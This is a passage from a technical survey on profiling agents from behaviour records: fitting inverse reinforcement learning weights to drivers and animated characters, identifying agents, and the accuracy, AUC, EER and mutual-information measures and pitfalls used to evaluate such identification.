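| Drive off the road, return to hit cars | 0.108 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
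| Stay in the middle lane, ignore traffic | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The collision weights separate the last two styles, which a count of collisions could not do. They are large for the driver who wants to crash and close to zero for the one who doesn't care. But other entries mean very little. The driver in the last row never left the middle lane, so his record contains no evidence that he dislikes the right lane more than the left, yet his weights for the two lanes (−0.510 and −0.277, respectively) suggest that he dislikes the right lane much more.

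Ziebart and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the observed features, they choose the most random one, because it builds in no further preferences. This distribution is the trajectory softmax, so maximum-entropy IRL is the same as the likelihood fit described above. It also handles imperfect behaviour, because a softmax model can treat a wrong turn as an improbable choice. Margin methods have trouble when no sensible weights make the observed behaviour clearly the best. The maximum-entropy fit returns a single list of weights, and its distribution is over trajectories, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) is misleading when it describes the method as finding a distribution over reward functions.

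Bayesian IRL produces a distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) combines prior beliefs about the reward with evidence from the expert's actions. For the driver with 55 highway trips, the result would be a long ridge of plausible weights running through both (0, 0.25) and (2, 1), and only the prior would limit its length. This profile shows uncertainty that a single point would leave out, but it takes more computation, because the usual algorithms try out thousands of candidate rewards and solve the planning problem for each. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation by trying out long-run values of actions instead, since the reward is easy to calculate from these values without planning.

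Gaussian-process IRL replaces the weighted sum with an unknown smooth function of the features, assuming that situations with similar features have similar rewards. Such a function can represent a driver who finds a one-second gap frightening, a two-second gap comfortable and a six-second gap irritating, which a single weight on the gap cannot do. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses a neural network for the same purpose. The drawback for profiling is that the result is no longer a short list of numbers with obvious meanings. A linear model can also represent this driver's preferences if it has a separate feature for each range of gap, but then it has many more weights to fit.

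### The styles of animated characters

In *Learning Behavior Styles with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Popović (2010) fitted weights to give animated characters a recognisable style. Designers had been adjusting reward functions by trial and error, which is tedious because a small change in one weight can transform the behaviour. In an example with just two features, less than 2 per cent of the possible weight directions produced an acceptable result.

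They tested three tasks, with three styles in each. In the first, a character followed a given direction by walking normally, walking backwards or running. In the second, it crossed a map with obstacles. It kept its distance from them in the normal style, jumped over them in the playful style, and watched the nearest one in the watchful style. The eight features included time, jumping, distance from obstacles and whether the character faced the closest obstacle. Three examples per style were enough to produce characters that worked on all nine test maps.

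The third task came closest to profiling a person. A human player steered a character through a corridor while bombs fell, and acted out a relaxed style, a scared style and a procrastinating style, in which the character moved away only at the last moment. Lee and Popović fitted weights for seven features to about a minute of play per style, and the weights also worked with a different sequence of bombs. They then transferred the weights to a map where the floor was gradually falling away. Averaging the weights of two styles produced intermediate styles, which would be difficult to create with a list of rules.

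The researchers modified Abbeel and Ng's algorithm because it produces a mixture of policies, which is useless for animation. Alternating at random between standing still and running may match the average speed of a walk, but it doesn't look like walking. Their version searches for the single policy closest to the examples. For the procrastinating style, the original algorithm's best policy was about eight times as far from the examples as theirs.

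Lee and Popović judged most of the results by eye and called them satisfactory. The player deliberately exaggerated each style. The experiment is good evidence that a few weights can reproduce a style of movement in a new setting, but weaker evidence that they can capture the differences between people moving naturally.

### The weights of real drivers

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on each route. On trips left out of the fit, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always took the fastest route. The real routes were, on average, almost three times as probable under the trajectory model as under the junction model. But the researchers fitted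 one set of weights to all the drivers, so the weights don't show how individual drivers differ.

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted separate weights for each of 100 vehicles on US Highway 101. They assumed that a driver considers about thirty possible paths for the next five seconds, with different speeds and lanes, and picks one by the softmax rule. The eight features were speed, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), closeness to the car in front, closeness to the car behind, collisions, and how hard the manoeuvre would make other drivers brake. They set the collision weight by hand at −10 and fitted the other seven.

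To measure accuracy, they took the three most probable paths and recorded how far the nearest one ended from the car's real position. The average error was 2.07 metres with personal weights and 2.68 metres with shared weights. A standard pair of traffic models had an error of 4.50 metres, but it was scored on a single path per scene rather than the nearest of three.

The advantage of personal weights may also be smaller than it looks. The data covered only 50 to 70 seconds of each car's journey. The researchers cut this into 50 five-second pieces, using 35 to fit the weights and 15 to test them. Fifty pieces of that length must overlap, so the test pieces shared moments with the pieces used for fitting. The shared weights were fitted to only 20 vehicles, so for most cars they had no such overlap with the test data. Some of the 0.6-metre difference probably reflects the traffic around each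 car during that minute rather than the driver's lasting preferences.

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) reports a much less favourable result. The researchers took 5,581 lane changes on German motorways and tried to fit four weights to each, for speed, keeping to a lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. They found weights for only 3,279. They then put a simulated driver with the fitted weights into the same scene the weights came from, with perfect knowledge of what the other cars would do. The simulated driver changed lanes, as the human driver had, in 40.2 per cent of cases. It collided in 26.7 per cent, left the road in 15.0 per cent and stayed in its lane in the rest.

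The two studies can be reconciled because they used the weights differently. Huang and colleagues used them to rank a short list of smooth, mostly reasonable paths. Siebinga and colleagues let the simulated driver steer freely, so it could find behaviour that scored well but that no human would consider. The simulated driver also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which probably made the results worse.

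*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) reports a similar problem with small personal vehicles travelling in pairs. It treats each recorded instant as one choice from a set of candidate movements. The fitted weights gave the human driver's choice a typical probability of about 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for equal weights and 0.8 per cent for guessing. The researchers still changed several weights before using them to control a vehicle. A fit to single instants cannot reveal problems that build up slowly, such as two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides.

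Weights can also vary with the road. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, used twelve features to make an automated car drive more like a human, and fitted the weights separately for straight and curvy roads. The fit started from weights that an expert had tuned by hand, and brought the car's path 22 per cent closer to the human's on the straight road and 4 per cent closer on the curvy one. The researchers present having separate weights for each environment as an advantage, and it may be one for controlling a car. In a profile, though, weights that change with the road suggest that they describe the road as well as the driver.

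### Pooling people with short records

Fitting weights to one person's short record can give absurd results. If a driver has made three trips and taken the highway each time, the likelihood keeps rising as the highway's score grows relative to the alternative's, so the best-fitting weights are infinite. Huang and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Pulling them towards the average person's weights is more sensible, because a weight of zero means indifference, and few drivers are indifferent to delay or danger.

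Suppose the highway's lead over the city averages 0.2 across many drivers, with a standard deviation of 1. Combining this with the three highway trips gives an estimated lead of about 1.0, or a 73 per cent chance that the driver takes the highway next time. After thirty highway trips in a row, the estimated chance rises to 92 per cent, as the driver's own record gradually outweighs the group's. This method, called partial pooling, usually improves predictions for people with little data. It also makes them look more alike than they are, which is a drawback when the goal is to tell them apart.

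Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) pooled drivers by type in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*. They fitted weights to 42 drivers in Michigan, each with 11 to 60 recorded episodes of following another car. They divided speed and distance into five ranges each and gave every combination its own feature, 25 in all. One driver's largest weight, for example, was on driving at 28 to 33 metres per second with a gap of 24 to 48 metres. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 42 lists of weights into four groups.

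For a new driver with at most ten episodes, the researchers compared the driver's speeds and distances with those of each group and assigned the average weights of the most similar group, instead of fitting weights individually. They tested this method on seven drivers who had enough remaining episodes for a direct fit. With fewer than six episodes, the assigned group was correct less than 60 per cent of the time. The best result was 85.7 per cent, or six of the seven drivers.

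Seven drivers are too few to establish how well this works. Drivers in one group apparently preferred low speeds and short gaps, but Sheng and colleagues note that this is the usual strategy in heavy traffic, so some of these drivers may simply have had a busier commute. Because there is a feature for each combination of speed and distance, the weights resemble a count of how much time the driver spent at each combination, which also depends on traffic.

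### Choices that distort the weights

If the model omits a feature that matters to the agent, the remaining weights absorb its effect. Suppose the driver with weights (2, 1) also dislikes traffic lights, which adds 0.5 to the highway's lead over the city. The highway's probability rises from 55 to 67 per cent. In a model without traffic lights, only the time and fuel weights can account for the increase. If the second menu, where lights make no difference, has already fixed the efficiency weight at 2, the sustainability weight rises from 1 to about 1.6. The model then fits both menus perfectly but overstates how much the driver cares about saving fuel.

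Siebinga and colleagues knew that their model had a gap of this kind. German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and none of the four features represented that rule, so the researchers left out all lane changes to the right. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of an omission by removing the feature for making other drivers brake. The test error rose from 2.07 to 2.20 metres with personal weights and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres with shared weights. The error may have risen less with personal weights because each driver's other weights could adjust to compensate, which helps prediction but makes the weights harder to interpret. Lee and Popović add features when the fitted character visibly behaves differently from the example. This catches omissions that spoil the imitation, but it would miss the driver who dislikes traffic lights.

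Correlated features cause a different problem. If every slower route saves fuel in the same proportion, every menu repeats the same equation, and no number of trips can separate a wish to save fuel from a tolerance of delay. An almost perfect correlation is nearly as bad. Suppose the second menu had a feature difference of (−0.6, 1.5), which is close to twice the original (−0.3, 0.8). Weights (2, 1) and (0, 0.25) would then predict 57.4 and 59.3 per cent, and the observer would need about 3,000 trips to tell them apart. Both sets of weights would still predict choices on similar menus well. In a simulation based on Shanghai's roads, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that correlations among the values made drivers' priorities harder to learn.

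The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. Ana's −5 per litre is the same preference as about −23 per imperial gallon, but in gallons fuel looks far more important to her than time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show this with the two routes. Efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability, and the city route is more efficient, but the driver prefers the highway because its fuel advantage is large in the units they chose. Units can also change the fit when a penalty pulls the weights towards zero, because a feature measured in larger units needs a larger weight, which incurs a larger penalty.

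The usual remedy is to put all features on a common scale. Huang and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the data, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The weights are then comparable within that dataset, but they depend on those largest values. Adding one exceptionally fast car to the data would change every other driver's weight on speed.

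## Measuring how well profiles tell agents apart

Counts and fitted weights both reduce a driver's log to a short list of numbers. Researchers test whether the list identifies the driver by trying it on driving that wasn't used to compute it.

### The basic test

1. Split each agent's record into a reference set, which keeps the agent's name, and a query set, which loses it. No trip, game or task should be in both.
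2. Build a profile from each set separately, by the same method.
3. Compare each query profile with every reference profile and choose the closest.
4. Count how often the closest profile belongs to the right agent.

In the main chess test by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, each player had 100 reference games and 100 query games. The researchers looked for 578 players among 2,844 candidates. The size of the candidate pool sets the difficulty, because the program can confuse a player with anyone in it.

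A common way to compare two profiles a and b is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a·b is the dot product and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It equals 1 when the profiles point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose Ana's shares of accelerating, holding speed and braking are (0.25, 0.65, 0.10), Ben's are (0.20, 0.55, 0.25), and an unlabelled log has (0.24, 0.62, 0.14). The log's similarity is 0.998 to Ana's profile and 0.981 to Ben's, so the program attributes it to Ana. Both figures are close to 1 because everybody spends most of the time holding their speed. If the program first subtracts the average driver's profile, say (0.22, 0.60, 0.18), the similarities become 0.99 and −0.97.

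A high similarity therefore means little until we know how similar the other candidates are. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) matched records of AI coding agents. When they used only the rates of four kinds of action, the average similarity was 0.971 between two profiles of the same agent and 0.966 between an agent and the most similar other agent. They still picked the right agent from 111 candidates 62.6 per cent of the time.

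### What the program has to decide

In closed-set identification, the right agent is certain to be among the candidates, so the program can always return the closest match. Investigators can rarely be sure of this. If a third neighbour borrowed Ana's car, a closed-set program would still attribute the trip to Ana or Ben.

Open-set identification allows the answer "none of these", usually by rejecting any match below a minimum similarity. The program can then wrongly reject a correct match, and its accuracy depends on what share of the queries come from agents it has no profile for. *Driver2vec* (2021), which identifies drivers from ten seconds of sensor data, includes an open-set test. In *TEMPEST*, Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026) tested a newer driver-recognition program on closed sets only, and they describe rejecting unknown drivers as an open problem.

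In verification, the program accepts or rejects a claim about who the agent is, for example that the person driving Ana's car is Ana. In clustering, the program sorts unlabelled records into groups, ideally one for each agent. A stock exchange might use clustering to find out how many different trading programs are active.

### Scores for naming an agent

Top-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the closest candidate is the right one. With C equally likely candidates, a random guess is right with probability 1/C. Top-k accuracy counts a success whenever the right agent is among the k closest, which suits an investigator who can check a short list by hand. It also makes weak methods look better, because a random list of k candidates includes the right one with probability k/C. Among 45 truck drivers, Musgrove and colleagues' program reached 91 per cent for top-1, 96 per cent for top-3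 and 99 per cent for top-5. An older method, DriverRep, needed a list of 15 drivers to pass 90 per cent, and a random list of that length would include the right driver a third of the time.

Some researchers report accuracy as a multiple of chance, which can mislead in the other direction by making a program seem to improve as its accuracy falls. *Driver2vec* identified the right driver 83.1 per cent of the time between two drivers, 62.5 per cent among five and 15 per cent among 51. These results are 1.7, 3.1 and 7.7 times chance.

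Chance accuracy is also higher than 1/C when some agents supply more queries than others. In the driving logs of Wang and colleagues, ten of 449 drivers account for 39 per cent of the driving time. If a test drew its queries in proportion to driving time, a program that always named the driver with the most driving time would be right on at least 3.9 per cent of queries, compared with 0.2 per cent for a random guess.

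Macro-F1 deals with this imbalance by giving every agent equal weight. For Ana, precision is the share of the records attributed to her that are really hers, and recall is the share of her records that the program attributes to her. Her F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all agents. A program that ignores rarely recorded drivers gets a low macro-F1 even if its accuracy is high. The average can still hide individual failures. In *Automatic Driver Identification from In-Vehicle Network Logs* (2019), where a separate model tried to distinguish each of 33 drivers from the rest, accuracy for the easiest driver was at least 95 per cent, while for the hardest it never passed 46 per cent.

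### Scores for verification

A verification program accepts a claim if the similarity is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the program accept more impostors but reject fewer genuine drivers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of genuine claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random genuine claim scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine claims rejected equals the share of false claims accepted.

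Musgrove and colleagues calculated all of these scores for a neural network that they had trained in three different ways. The table gives the results for the 45 truck drivers as percentages, and a lower EER is better.

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST | 91.2 | 91.4 | 99.5 | 3.0 |
| DriverRep, trained with driver labels | 57.4 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 11.1 |
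| DriverRep, original training | 33.4 | 31.6 | 87.6 | 20.6 |

The original DriverRep names the wrong driver two times out of three, despite a seemingly good AUC of 87.6 per cent. AUC depends on comparisons with one other driver at a time, whereas naming the driver requires ranking the right one above all 44 others. Many of the pairs compared are also easy to tell apart, and adding more easy pairs raises the AUC.

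The EER describes a single threshold, which may not be the one a user needs. A bank that can tolerate only one false acceptance in a thousand learns little from an EER of 3 per cent. In *FETA*, a study of how to recognise phone users by their swipes, Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) treat the EER as a good measure of average performance but also report the ROC curve for this reason. Researchers also usually find the equal-error threshold from the test results, whereas a working system needs a threshold before any impostor tries to use it.

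### When the target is rare

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when the targets are rare. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 12,064 Reddit accounts, including 99 that Reddit had linked to a Russian influence operation. A hypothetical detector that catches 99 per cent of the linked accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag about 98 linked accounts (0.99 × 99) and about 120 ordinary users (0.01 × 11,965). Only 98 of its 218 alarms, or 45 per cent, would be correct.

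Accuracy is misleading here because only 0.8 per cent of cases should raise an alarm. This detector is 99 per cent accurate, but a program that never raises an alarm is 99.2 per cent accurate. Macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight, is 0.81 for the detector and 0.50 for that program.

However, macro-F1 depends on the mix of accounts in the test. The same detector scores 0.99 on a balanced sample of 99 target accounts and 99 ordinary ones. Schneider and colleagues' best result, 94.9 per cent, also comes from balanced samples. If their detector erred equally often in both groups, only about 13 per cent of its alarms would be right in the full collection. Ordinary users outnumber such accounts by far more on Reddit as a whole. With a million ordinary users and the same 99 targets, even the imaginary detector would be right in only 1 per cent of its alarms.

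### Scores for grouping

A clustering program produces groups without names, so its score has to measure how well the groups line up with the agents. The usual choice is normalised mutual information. Let g be the true agent behind a record and c the group the program puts it in. The entropy H(g) = −Σ p ln p, where p is each agent's share of the records, measures how uncertain we are about the agent before we know the group. H(g | c) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference, and the most common normalised version divides it by the average of the two entropies:

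NMI = [H(g) − H(g | c)] / ½[H(g) + H(c)].

Normalised mutual information is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the groups carry no information about the agents. It can be well above 0 even when a program has found no similarities between logs. Suppose 100 logs come from ten drivers, ten logs each, and the program puts every log in its own group. Each group contains only one log, so knowing a log's group identifies its driver. The mutual information is therefore ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the highest possible value, and the normalised score is 2.30 / [½(2.30 + 4.61)] = 0.67.

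*Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) uses this extreme case to show that the measure favours too many groups. It also points out that random groupings of a finite set of records score above zero on average. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the average score of random groupings with the same group sizes. Jerdee and colleagues prefer reduced mutual information, which subtracts the information needed to describe how the groups and agents overlap. Either correction gives the hundred single-log groups a score of zero. In the paper's tests on simulated networks, the choice of measure changed which algorithm ranked best.

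### Why record length and pool size matter

An accuracy of 80 per cent would be remarkable for picking out one agent among 50,000 from ten decisions, but poor for telling two agents apart from 10,000 decisions. A simple calculation shows how accuracy depends on both the length of the record and the number of candidates.

Suppose one driver accelerates at 60 per cent of amber lights and another at 50 per cent, and the log comes from the first. Each time she accelerates, the odds in her favour rise by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each time she doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Logarithms turn these factors into amounts that add up, and the average gain per light is

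0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 nats.

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and the average gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two drivers' policies. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so the observer needs about 4.6/0.020, or 230 decisions on average. About 6 per cent of records that long would still favour the wrong driver by chance. The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent, and two hundred lights in one traffic jam would provide much less information than two hundred independent decisions.

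With 999 rivals who all accelerate at half the lights, the observer needs about 570 decisions to reach the same odds against all of them together. Each tenfold increase in the pool adds only about 114 more. A bigger pool is a larger problem because it probably contains someone much more similar. Separating someone who accelerates at 60 per cent of lights from someone who does so at 59 per cent, with the same confidence, takes about 22,000 decisions.

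Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, use a method's accuracy in small pools of people to forecast its accuracy in larger ones. They start from the extreme case, in which some candidates have identical profiles. If four people share a profile, a program can do no better than pick one of them at random, and more people share profiles as the pool grows. The researchers derive a formula with two adjustable numbers, which they fit to the small-pool results. For a method that is right 99 per cent of the time among 100 people and 80 per cent among 1,000, they forecast about 21 per cent among 10,000. On 476 accuracy curves from many kinds of data, forecasts for pools ten times larger were typically off by about five percentage points.

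Accuracy can fall much more slowly as the pool grows, as it did in *Expanding the attack surface*, which identified people from location and grocery-shopping records. The decline also depends on the method. When Musgrove and colleagues went from ten truck drivers to 45, TEMPEST's accuracy fell from 95.1 to 90.5 per cent and DriverRep's from 64.1 to 31.7 per cent. Small pools also give unstable results. Across random draws of ten drivers, DriverRep's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points.

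Accuracy can depend more on who is in the pool than on how many. McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified 30.8 per cent of a set of top-ranked chess players from a pool of 2,157 such players. Adding 2,844 amateurs more than doubled the pool, but accuracy fell only to 30.1 per cent because their program seldom mistook a top player for an amateur.

Extra data helps most when records are short. In *Automatic Driver Identification from In-Vehicle Network Logs*, average accuracy across drivers rose from 75 to 85 per cent as the samples got longer, with smaller gains for each extra minute. Longer records also have a drawback for verification, since, as Georgiev and colleagues point out, a system that combines many swipes before deciding lets an impostor make that many swipes on the phone.

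### Shortcuts that inflate accuracy

High accuracy shows that some feature of the records differs between agents and stays the same between an agent's reference and query sets. That feature may be unrelated to how the agents make decisions. The table lists other common explanations for high accuracy, with a test for each.

| Shortcut | How it could give Ana away | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised routine | She starts every trip with the same five turns | Discard the routine part, as researchers do with chess openings, and see how well a program does with that part alone |
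| Skill | She is the best driver in the pool | Use only candidates of similar skill |
| Different tasks | Only she drives to the airport | Give every agent the same tasks, or compare matched situations |
| Same session | Both sets contain pieces of one wet morning | Put whole sessions in one set or the other, with the query sessions later |
| Logging artefacts | Her device rounds speeds differently | Convert all logs to one format, then try to predict the device from the converted logs |
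| Equipment and place | Her car accelerates slowly, or her street has speed bumps | Compare drivers of the same model of car under similar conditions |
| Familiar impostors | The program trained on the people who later pose as her | Use impostors who were not in the training data |

Training and testing on the same session can greatly inflate accuracy. To demonstrate this, Musgrove and colleagues cut drives into 60-second windows and divided the windows at random between training and testing. All the programs they tested, including DriverRep, scored above 99 per cent. When they trained on the first 80 per cent of each drive and tested on the rest, DriverRep fell to 33.4 per cent and TEMPEST to 91.2. This was still an easy test, because each truck driver made only one trip, of 40 to 60 minutes, so the training and test windows came from the same trip. A second dataset had ten drivers with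 four drives each. When the researchers held out a whole drive for testing, TEMPEST identified 41 to 66 per cent of the windows and DriverRep 17 to 37 per cent. TEMPEST's score of 91.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise a driver the next day.

The problem also occurs outside driving. *Seeing Red* (2020) tried to verify people from pulse readings taken with a phone camera, and found average EERs above 20 per cent in most set-ups when the reference and test readings came from separate sessions.

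Georgiev and colleagues used swipes from 515 phone users to measure how several shortcuts affect the equal error rate (EER). Choosing the training swipes at random from a user's record, instead of from one continuous stretch, changed the EER by 3.8 percentage points. Mixing phone models changed it by 3.2 to 5.8 points, and training on the same impostors used in testing changed it by 2.55 points. In one common set-up, the combined effect was 8.9 points. They also reviewed 30 studies of swiping and found that 80 per cent had included the impostors in the training data.

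Wang and colleagues had driving logs in two formats, so they decoded every drive from a single format and confirmed that a classifier could no longer predict the format. To check for the effects of equipment and place, they compared a network given only the car's motion with one given only video of the road ahead. Both verified drivers well, with AUCs of 0.935 for motion and 0.937 for video. Among drivers of the same car model, the motion network's AUC fell to 0.887, presumably because it had been using differences between vehicles. The video network's AUC rose to 0.962, since each driver still drove in familiar places. The researchers then matched pairs of records by car model, type of driving, speed and, where it applied, distance from the car ahead. The AUC fell to 0.675 for video and 0.811 for motion, so some of the motion network's success does seem to come from the driver. The matched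 score may even understate how well the motion network tells drivers apart, because following distance is part of a driver's style and matching removes much of that difference.

Task differences are harder to remove after the fact. Badertdinov and Golubev identified 85.1 per cent of their 111 coding agents across separate sets of software projects, using a fuller profile, but they warn that the agents had not all worked on the same mix of tasks. They also tested 16 agents on the same 111 tasks, measuring each agent against the others' average on each task. Accuracy was 90.3 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. This is better evidence of differences between the agents themselves, although it is also much easier to identify an agent among 16 than among 111.

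The same caution applies to the chess test that controlled for skill. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues' program had to distinguish among players within 100 rating points of one another, its accuracy ranged from 92.5 to 100 per cent, compared with 86 per cent in the main test. But these groups contained only 19 to 522 players, while the main test had 2,844 candidates. The program can recognise players without relying on differences in strength, but we cannot tell from these figures how much such differences help it in the larger pool.

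## Whether fitted weights identify agents better than counts

An observer fits weights to the same record that she could simply count, so the weights cannot add any information about the agent. They usually leave some out. If the model is a softmax rule in each state, the logarithm of the likelihood is

L(w) = Σ N(s, a) log P(a | s, w),

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and the sum runs over all states and actions. The record enters this formula only through the counts. Two drivers with the same table of counts will therefore get the same weights, and two drivers with different tables may get the same weights too.

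With long enough records, then, the full table of counts should identify agents at least as well as fitted weights. This may not hold for short records, because most entries in a large table will be empty or based on one or two visits. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward function can be much more compact than a policy, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of how to infer preferences from behaviour, repeats the point. Researchers have tested whether this compactness is worth the lost detail and reached different conclusions.

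### Simulated agents on a grid

Qiao and Beling simulated 400 agents on a 10 by 10 grid. At each step, an agent chose one of four directions or stayed put. It moved as chosen with probability 0.65, stayed where it was with probability 0.15, and moved in a random direction with probability 0.2. Half the agents followed noisy versions of one policy and half of another. One group might represent travellers who prefer the scenery near the border, and the other travellers who cut through the centre to avoid traffic. Each recorded trajectory had only six steps, because the groups are easy to tell apart once the agents reach their destinations.

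The researchers built four profiles of each agent. Two were computed directly from the record. One was the average sequence of squares and actions, and the other was the feature expectations, a discounted total based on the squares visited. The remaining two were reward functions, one fitted by Abbeel and Ng's method and one by Gaussian-process IRL. For each kind of profile, a standard clustering algorithm sorted the agents into two groups. The table gives the normalised mutual information between these groups and the true ones.

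| Trajectories per agent | Average sequence | Feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng's method | Gaussian-process IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.775 |
| 20 | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.811 |
| 200 | 0.165 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.815 |

If errors were equally common in both groups, a score of 0.775 would mean that about 14 of the 400 agents were put in the wrong group. The best score without a fitted reward, 0.165, would mean that about 106 were.

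Fitting a reward evidently doesn't help by itself, since Abbeel and Ng's method did as badly as the simple summaries. That method tries to match the agent's feature expectations, and six steps are too few to estimate them well. Gaussian-process IRL treats each action as separate evidence that the agent preferred it to the alternatives in that square. It also assumes that similar squares have similar rewards.

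However, the simple summaries were weak baselines. Feature expectations record only where the agent ended up, which depended partly on luck, and not the actions it took. The average sequence treats the code numbers of actions as quantities. If up is 1, right is 2 and down is 3, an agent that goes up half the time and down half the time has the same average action as one that always goes right. Qiao and Beling did not test a table of how often an agent takes each action in each square. Such a table might have done quite well, because sixteen trajectories contain 96 decisions and all start from the same square.

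There is also some doubt about how the agents made their decisions. *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (Qiao and Beling, 2013), a preprint of the same work, describes adding noise to two reward functions and having each agent act optimally for its own reward function. The published paper describes adding noise to two policies, yet its scores are identical to the preprint's. If the preprint is right, the agents planned just as the IRL model assumes, which would have made them easier for IRL to recognise.

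### Hiring rules that the model could not represent

Qiao and Beling's second experiment avoids this problem by using agents that mostly did not plan as the model assumes. It is based on the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants one at a time, in random order, and must hire or reject each on the spot. She wants to hire the best applicant, but she can rank each one only against those she has already seen. A candidate is an applicant who is the best so far. In a large pool, the optimal strategy is to reject the first 37 per cent of applicants and then hire the next candidate.

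Earlier experiments had found that people's choices look like mixtures of three rules. Under the cutoff rule, a person rejects a fixed number of applicants and then takes the next candidate. Under the non-candidate rule, they take the first candidate after a long enough run of non-candidates. Under the candidate-counting rule, they pass over a fixed number of candidates and take the next one. Qiao and Beling could not get the original records of people's choices, so they simulated agents that followed these rules.

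Their decision model had one state for each position in the queue at which a candidate could appear, and two actions, accept and reject. The states did not record earlier applicants, so only the cutoff rule can be written as a policy. The other rules depend on what happened before.

Both the fitted rewards and the simple statistics distinguished the three rules with 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then tried to separate agents that used the same rule with different settings. For each rule, they simulated 100 agents at each of three settings, with some individual variation, for a total of 300. The table again gives normalised mutual information. "Counts" means statistics calculated directly from the record.

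| Hiring problems observed | Cutoff: counts | Cutoff: rewards | Non-candidate: counts | Non-candidate: rewards | Candidate-counting: counts | Candidate-counting: rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 41 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 81 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 91 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

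Counts can fail on short records. Suppose Carla and Dev both start accepting candidates at the 30th applicant, and Eva starts at the 10th. Carla meets candidates at positions 1, 22 and 34, Dev at 1, 25 and 41, and Eva at 1, 3 and 14. Each hires the last candidate they meet. Any two of these records share only position 1, so a count of visited positions makes Carla as different from Dev as from Eva.

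Someone who knows that Carla, Dev and Eva follow cutoff rules can do better. Carla's cutoff must lie between 23 and 34, Dev's between 26 and 41, and Eva's between 4 and 14, so Carla and Dev may well have the same setting, and Eva must have a different one. Fitting a reward probably helps in a similar way. In the model, the value of rejecting a candidate depends on what may come later, so a choice at one position affects the model's predictions at others.

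Rewards also did much better than counts on the non-candidate rule, although the model cannot represent that rule. An agent that waits for a longer run of non-candidates tends to hire later, and a reward function can reproduce this as a preference for late applicants. The fitted rewards are therefore useful for identifying the agent, even though they misdescribe its reasoning.

On the candidate-counting rule, rewards stopped improving after about 41 problems, and by 81 the counts were doing better. This is probably because an agent that always hires the third candidate will have three candidates in nearly every record, wherever they appear in the queue. The number of visits therefore reveals the agent's setting, but a model in which decisions depend only on position can't represent it simply. With few records, the candidates' random positions hide this pattern from the clustering algorithm,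 but with many records they average out.

### Battle plans

Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, compared inferred rewards with behaviour in a richer setting. They used 36 matches of a combat game between two computer-controlled forces of about ten soldiers each. They recorded each soldier's position and health every three seconds. The red force always attacked directly, while the blue force used an assault strategy in 12 matches, a flanking strategy in 13 and a fallback strategy in 11. The task was to identify which strategy the blue force used in each match.

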